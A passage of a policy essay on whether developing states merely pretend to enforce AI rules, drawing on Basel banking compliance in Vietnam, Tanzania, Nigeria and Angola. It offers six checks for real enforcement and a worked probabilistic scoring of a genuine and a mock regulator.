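No institution now presses poor states over AI the way lenders pressed East Asia after 1997, and no state loses access to dollars for lack of an AI law. The pressure comes from summit declarations, regulators' networks and European customers. Governments can satisfy much of it with a signature, so they don't need elaborate pretence for now. They can also still refuse openly, as Kenyan senators did when they rejected the AI bill because of its cost to local developers. Kenyans at least know that they have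 no such law. The pressure would grow if the United Nations' proposed AI fund, or a development bank, began to pay governments for having an AI law or a safety institute.

Developers have little reason to resist AI rules in a state that can't enforce them against developers. The people who stand to lose are closer to the government, such as a minister who announced a chatbot before anyone had tested it, a reseller with friends in the cabinet, or a bank that would have to replace its credit-scoring system. The state is also a large buyer of AI, much as the Angolan state was a large owner of banks. The example state's purchasing rule is therefore the one its own ministers can most easily waive, and outsiders should check it first for exceptions.

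Compliance is harder for outsiders to check in AI than in banking. Banks publish accounts and face outside auditors, and BESA still hid its borrowers until it collapsed. Government contracts for AI are often confidential, and suppliers rarely publish their failures. Public chatbots are an exception, because a journalist or foreign regulator can question them as easily as a patient can.

Of Walter's conditions, poor visibility already holds for AI, the costs fall largely on people close to the government, and the pressure is mild but could rise quickly. For now, this combination favours setting up empty offices and signing easy commitments. It favours more deliberate pretence later, once money depends on having the right institutions.

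Jones found that banking regulators seemed to earn about the same reputation whether they adopted Basel II and III partly or fully, because investors and foreign regulators did not look closely enough to tell the difference. A government that adopts and enforces three AI duties would probably lose little standing abroad by leaving out the other ten, so it should be less tempted to pretend to comply with them.

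### Whether paper rules become real

Defenders of unenforced rules reply that a rule must exist before anyone can enforce it. A court may apply it, a journalist may compare it with what officials do, or a new head of the regulator may decide to use it.

In 2021 Kenya's High Court ruled that the government had broken the law by starting to issue digital identity cards without first assessing the risks to personal data, as the Data Protection Act of 2019 required. Because the duty was in a statute, the Katiba Institute, a civil society group, had grounds to bring the case.

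The banking cases are less encouraging. Summaries of four of the eleven describe a wide gap between rules and enforcement at some point.

| Country | When the gap was widest | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 1991 to 2008 | From 2009 a new central bank governor with international connections made the Basel standards a priority, and regional commitments added pressure |
| Vietnam | 2006 to 2013 | More genuine enforcement from 2014, after the economy recovered and banks began to want foreign investors |
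| Nigeria | From 2014 | Slow enforcement; the end of pandemic-era concessions in 2025 |
| Angola | From 1991 | Many new rules from 2014, which officials applied selectively |

Two of the four countries moved clearly towards real enforcement, Vietnam after about eight years and Tanzania after about eighteen. Four countries are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Still, the summaries credit a new governor, an economic recovery and a change in what banks wanted, and none mentions a court or a journalist.

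Vietnam shows how the first step can stall. Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh, in *Vietnam*, write that reformers in the ruling party used Basel standards to discipline state-owned banks, while conservatives feared that the standards would expose those banks' weaknesses. The central bank planned to comply with Basel II by 2010, but after a banking crisis broke out, both factions agreed to hold back. Enforcing the capital rules would have forced the state either to put money it didn't have into its banks or to let in foreign owners. Vietnam has made real but incomplete progress since 2014, and the two researchers still describe a high degree of leniency. According to The Saigon Times' *credit growth quota*, a 2025 central bank circular moved the country significantly closer to Basel III, nearly twenty years after the first plans for Basel II.

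An eight-year delay before enforcement may be acceptable for a rule about bank capital, since a bank in 2014 still had loans and capital much as it had in 2006. A developer that replaces its model every three months would release 32 versions in that time. An AI rule that names a particular test or computing threshold would probably be useless before anyone enforced it. A rule that requires hospitals to have a clinician review a diagnosis would stay useful longer.

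Rules that exist only on paper can also do harm. New legislation helped Angola get off an international list of countries with weak controls on money laundering in 2016, before the country had enforced it. That year, a senior Angolan official wrote that the country should apply the reforms it had passed before committing to more. Officials can also use a dormant rule against a rival and ignore it for a friend, as the foreign banker's complaint about state banks suggests.

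An AI law that a government does not mean to enforce is most likely to be a first step toward real regulation where courts are independent and groups like the Katiba Institute can afford to sue. Where neither is true, passing such a law probably makes a real one less likely for some years, because the government can point to the existing statute whenever it is asked to do more.

### Six signs and how to fake them

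Journalists, auditors and foreign partners can look for signs that a government does what its AI rules require. A government that only pretends to comply can produce every one of these signs, so each needs a follow-up check.

| Sign | How to fake it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The office spends its budget | Spend it on a launch conference, travel and a consultant's strategy | At least half goes on staff, testing and training |
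| It receives incident reports and acts on them | Tell civil servants to file reports, or count every complaint as an incident | At least one report in ten leads to a dated action within 30 days |
| An evaluation changes a decision | Announce a change that the supplier had already planned | Papers from before and after the decision, with the evaluation dated in between |
| It refuses a product or imposes a fine | Fine a small firm or a political opponent, and never collect | The refusal held or somebody paid, and the target was a state body or a large company |
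| A named official is responsible | Give the title to somebody with no time or authority | The official answers a question about one particular decision within ten working days |
| Tests have a stated pass mark | Set it so low that every product passes, or choose it after seeing the results | Officials published it before the test, and at least one product has failed |

The thresholds are judgements, and another reviewer might choose different ones. Each check tests for something that takes time, money or political goodwill to produce. The fourth is the hardest to fake because a government has to displease somebody with influence, and the fifth is the easiest because any ministry with a good press office can answer a letter.

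An honest office may also fail some of these checks. It may have refused no applications because suppliers with poor evidence stopped applying. A new office may have received few reports because hardly anyone knows about it yet, and a regulator in a very small country may never have reason to fine a large company.

### Scoring two versions of the example state

Suppose two versions of the example state each set up a six-person office with a million-dollar budget. One intends to use the office, and the other wants to satisfy a donor. After a year, a reviewer from a neighbouring country scores both.

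| Sign | Real version | Mock version |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $640,000 spent, $540,000 of it on staff, testing and training. Passes the check. | $950,000 spent, $250,000 of it on staff, testing and training. Fails. |
| Reports | 46 received; 9 led to a warning or a contract change within 30 days. Passes. | 380 received, mostly from civil servants; none led to action. Fails. |
| Changed decision | A draft contract let a chatbot suggest children's doses. Nurses found three dangerous answers in 300, and the signed contract forbids it. Passes. | A supplier added a disclaimer that it already used in other countries. Fails. |
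| Refusal or fine | None, though two suppliers withdrew when officials asked for evaluation reports. Sign absent. | A $5,000 fine on a start-up, which has not paid. Fails. |
| Named official | Answers in six working days. Passes. | Answers in two. Passes. |
| Pass mark | No dangerous answers in 300, but officials published it after the first test. Fails. | 80 percent acceptable answers, published in advance; all 12 products passed. Fails. |
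| Signs present | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Checks passed | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

A reviewer who only checked for the signs would rank the mock version higher, because it spent more of its budget, received eight times as many reports and answered letters faster. But its pass mark would allow 60 bad answers in 300.

The reviewer can work out how much the second score should count. Suppose an office that means it passes each check 70 percent of the time, because honest offices also make mistakes, and an office that is pretending passes 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that the checks are independent and the reviewer begins undecided. The chance that a real office passes the four checks that the first version passed, and misses the other two, is

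0.7^4 × 0.3^2 ≈ 0.0216

For a mock office it is

0.2^4 × 0.8^2 ≈ 0.0010

The first number is about 21 times the second, so the reviewer should be about 95 percent confident that the first version is real. The same calculation for a single pass gives about 97 percent confidence that the second version is mock. Three passes out of six would give only 69 percent confidence that an office is real, so the reviewer should return a year later. The 70 and 20 percent figures are assumptions. The checks are also not independent, because one official could prepare papers for several of them, so confidence should be somewhat lower in every case.

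The calculation also leaves out an office that tries hard but cannot cope, which might pass only one or two checks and look like a mock one. The Angolan case suggests that an overwhelmed regulator makes mistakes with everyone, while one that is pretending is strict with outsiders and lenient with friends. The reviewer can therefore ask for the inspection results and sort them by who owns each organisation.

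Suppose the mock version's inspector visited 25 state bodies and 25 private ones and found serious faults at five, all of them private. If faults were equally likely in both groups, the chance that all five would fall on the private side is

(25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.025

That is one chance in 40. It is not proof, since the ministries may have bought better products, but it would justify visiting some of the ministries that passed. If an overworked inspector had reached only 12 organisations and found two faults in state bodies and one in a private firm, the reviewer would have no such reason to be suspicious, and the country would need a second inspector more than criticism.

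A reviewer needs access to contracts, spending records and inspection results, which a government that is only pretending to comply will be reluctant to hand over. A donor or regional partner can ask for that access before it pays, when the government still has a reason to agree. Neighbouring regulators know the work but may go easy on one another, because each will be reviewed in turn. The national audit office doesn't have this conflict of interest, and in many countries it can already demand the spending records.
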